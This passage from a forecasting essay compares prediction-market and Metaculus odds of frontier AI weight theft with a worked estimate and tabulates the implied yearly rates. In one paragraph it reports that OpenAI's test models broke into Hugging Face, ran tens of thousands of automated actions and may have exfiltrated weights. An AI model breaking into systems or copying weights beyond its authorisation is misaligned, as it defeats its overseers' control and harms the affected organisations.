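A second market, Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a…*, has much more detailed rules. The victim must have annual revenue above $500 million, and the stolen model must have taken more than 10^26 calculations to train. A copy saved partway through training counts if training was at least 70% complete. The attackers must be sophisticated, and an authoritative source must specifically identify them as Russian. An accusation by one US intelligence agency is enough, but a security firm's report needs confirmation from a major news outlet. Employees count if they acted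 for Russian interests.

In December 2025 the market price was 50%, which implies 0.17 publicly attributed Russian thefts a year until 2030. Only three people had traded, and 50% is a common starting price for a new market, so the price is uninformative despite the question's precise resolution rules.

### Questions on Metaculus

OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face and, according to Axios, carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Metaculus, a website that scores people's probability forecasts for accuracy, later hosted a question about the break-in, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*. On 9 September 2026, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation before 2027 that the models had exfiltrated any OpenAI model weights.

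This number should not be converted to a yearly rate, because it concerns a single event that was already over. It combines the chance that the models copied weights with the chance that someone would confirm it by the end of the year. If forecasters thought a real theft had a 50% chance of being confirmed by then, their forecast implied a 14% chance that it had happened. They may instead have thought that theft was less likely and confirmation more likely.

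A broader question, Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…*, covers theft or leaks before 2030. Only six people had submitted forecasts by December 2024. "Any AI system" includes small and outdated models, and "leaked" would include another case like LLaMA's.

Including leaks raises the probability considerably. One leak in 16 developer-years implies 0.25 leaks a year across the four developers, which would give a 71% chance of at least one in five years, even if no one breaks in. That is probably too high, because developers now share private weights with fewer people. Still, a forecaster could reasonably give this question a high probability while expecting no theft by a foreign state.

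Metaculus has also resolved a question on an earlier model, OPT-175B. Meta offered researchers access to this 175-billion-parameter language model in May 2022. *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available…* (2022) asked whether a leak or hack would make the weights public by the start of 2023. Among 57 forecasters, the median forecast was 1% and the mean was 3.4%. No leak or hack made the weights public, so the question resolved no.

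A 1% chance over the question's eight months corresponds to a rate of 0.015 a year. About two months after the question closed, someone leaked LLaMA, which Meta had shared in a similar way. The 1% forecast earned a good score, but anyone who had applied it to Meta's next model would have been surprised by the leak. One good score is very little evidence of whether the true chance was 1% or 20%.

### A prediction without a probability

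The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, lists predictions for the coming year and grades them afterwards. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a prediction that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading developer, but gives no probability for it.

The report's past record is a crude substitute. Since 2018 it has graded 69 predictions, of which 33 (48%) were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. If the theft prediction were as likely to come true as the average one, its rate would be 0.65 a year. But many of the hits were much safer predictions, such as one that Nvidia's rivals would fail to significantly weaken its position. Only 2 of the 10 predictions in the latest round were hits, which would imply a rate of 0.22 a year.

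Neither figure is a good forecast of weight theft. The authors choose predictions partly for how interesting they are, and the past questions range from films to chip companies. This question also requires an AI-led attack, so a theft by a bribed employee would not count, and the graders would need to know about the theft.

### The forecasts beside the worked estimate

The table leaves out the Metaculus questions on the July incident and on theft or leaks before 2030. The last two rows apply the middle inputs for China to five developers, and the final row also assumes a 30% probability of disclosure.

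| Forecast | What counts as a yes | Probability | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop poll, in Dean | A state steals frontier weights from a US company | Above 50%, according to 78% of respondents | November 2024 to the end of 2029 | At least 0.14 |
| Manifold, four developers | One of them announces a theft by cyberattack | 41% | May to December 2026 | 0.81 |
| Manifold, Russia | An authoritative source attributes a theft to a Russian actor | 50% | December 2025 to the end of 2029 | 0.17 |
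| Metaculus, OPT-175B | A leak or hack makes one model's weights public | 1% | May to December 2022 | 0.015 |
| State of AI Report | An AI-led attack steals complete weights | 48%, if the past hit rate applies | About one year | 0.65 |
| Worked estimate | China steals weights from at least one of five developers | 23% | One year | 0.26 |
| Worked estimate, public thefts only | The same, and the theft becomes public | 8% | One year | 0.08 |

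The workshop poll fits the worked estimate well. At a rate of 0.26 a year, the chance of at least one theft over the poll's five-year period is 74%, so a forecaster who accepted the middle inputs would have agreed with the statement. A forecaster who used the low end of the corrected breach counts, 8% a year, would get 35% and would have disagreed. The poll therefore gives some support to the upper part of the range, though its participants had probably considered many of the same past breaches.

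The first Manifold market is much harder to reconcile with either. Announced thefts can't outnumber actual thefts for long, yet the market's rate is about six times the minimum that the poll implies. The market covers thefts by criminals as well as states, but criminals add very little to the rate in the worked estimate.

If every theft became public, the market's rate for each developer would be almost four times the worked estimate. The gap is wider if some thefts stay hidden. If 30% became public, 0.8 announcements a year would require about 2.7 thefts a year across four developers, giving each roughly an even chance of having its weights stolen every year. An older theft that surfaced in 2026 would also count if it happened after the market opened, but a small backlog could not explain so large a gap, which is most likely due to thin trading.

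The gap is even larger for the Russian market. The worked estimate for Russia assumed one attempt every five years against each developer, each with a 2% chance of success. With five developers and 30% of thefts becoming public, this gives 0.006 public thefts a year, less than a twentieth of the rate the market implies.

A forecaster should give these prices very little weight, but even a small weight can matter. For May to December 2026, the worked estimate gives about a 4% chance that one of the four developers suffers a theft by China that becomes public. Averaging in the Manifold price at a tenth of the total weight almost doubles that chance, to 8%.

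Dean's security definition suggests a different correction to the worked estimate. Under that definition, a developer that has reached only SL3 has less than a 95% chance of stopping a two-month attempt by an OC4 attacker, so each attempt has more than a 5% chance of success. In the middle inputs, China's routine operations have only a 2% chance of success against a developer at about SL3. If this were 5% and the other inputs stayed the same, the chance that China steals weights from at least one of five developers in a year would rise from 23% to 34%.

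That increase is plausible but far from certain. The reviews reported by the Financial Times rated the companies on RAND's scale, and a developer that lacks some of the measures for SL4 can still stop most of the state operations it faces.
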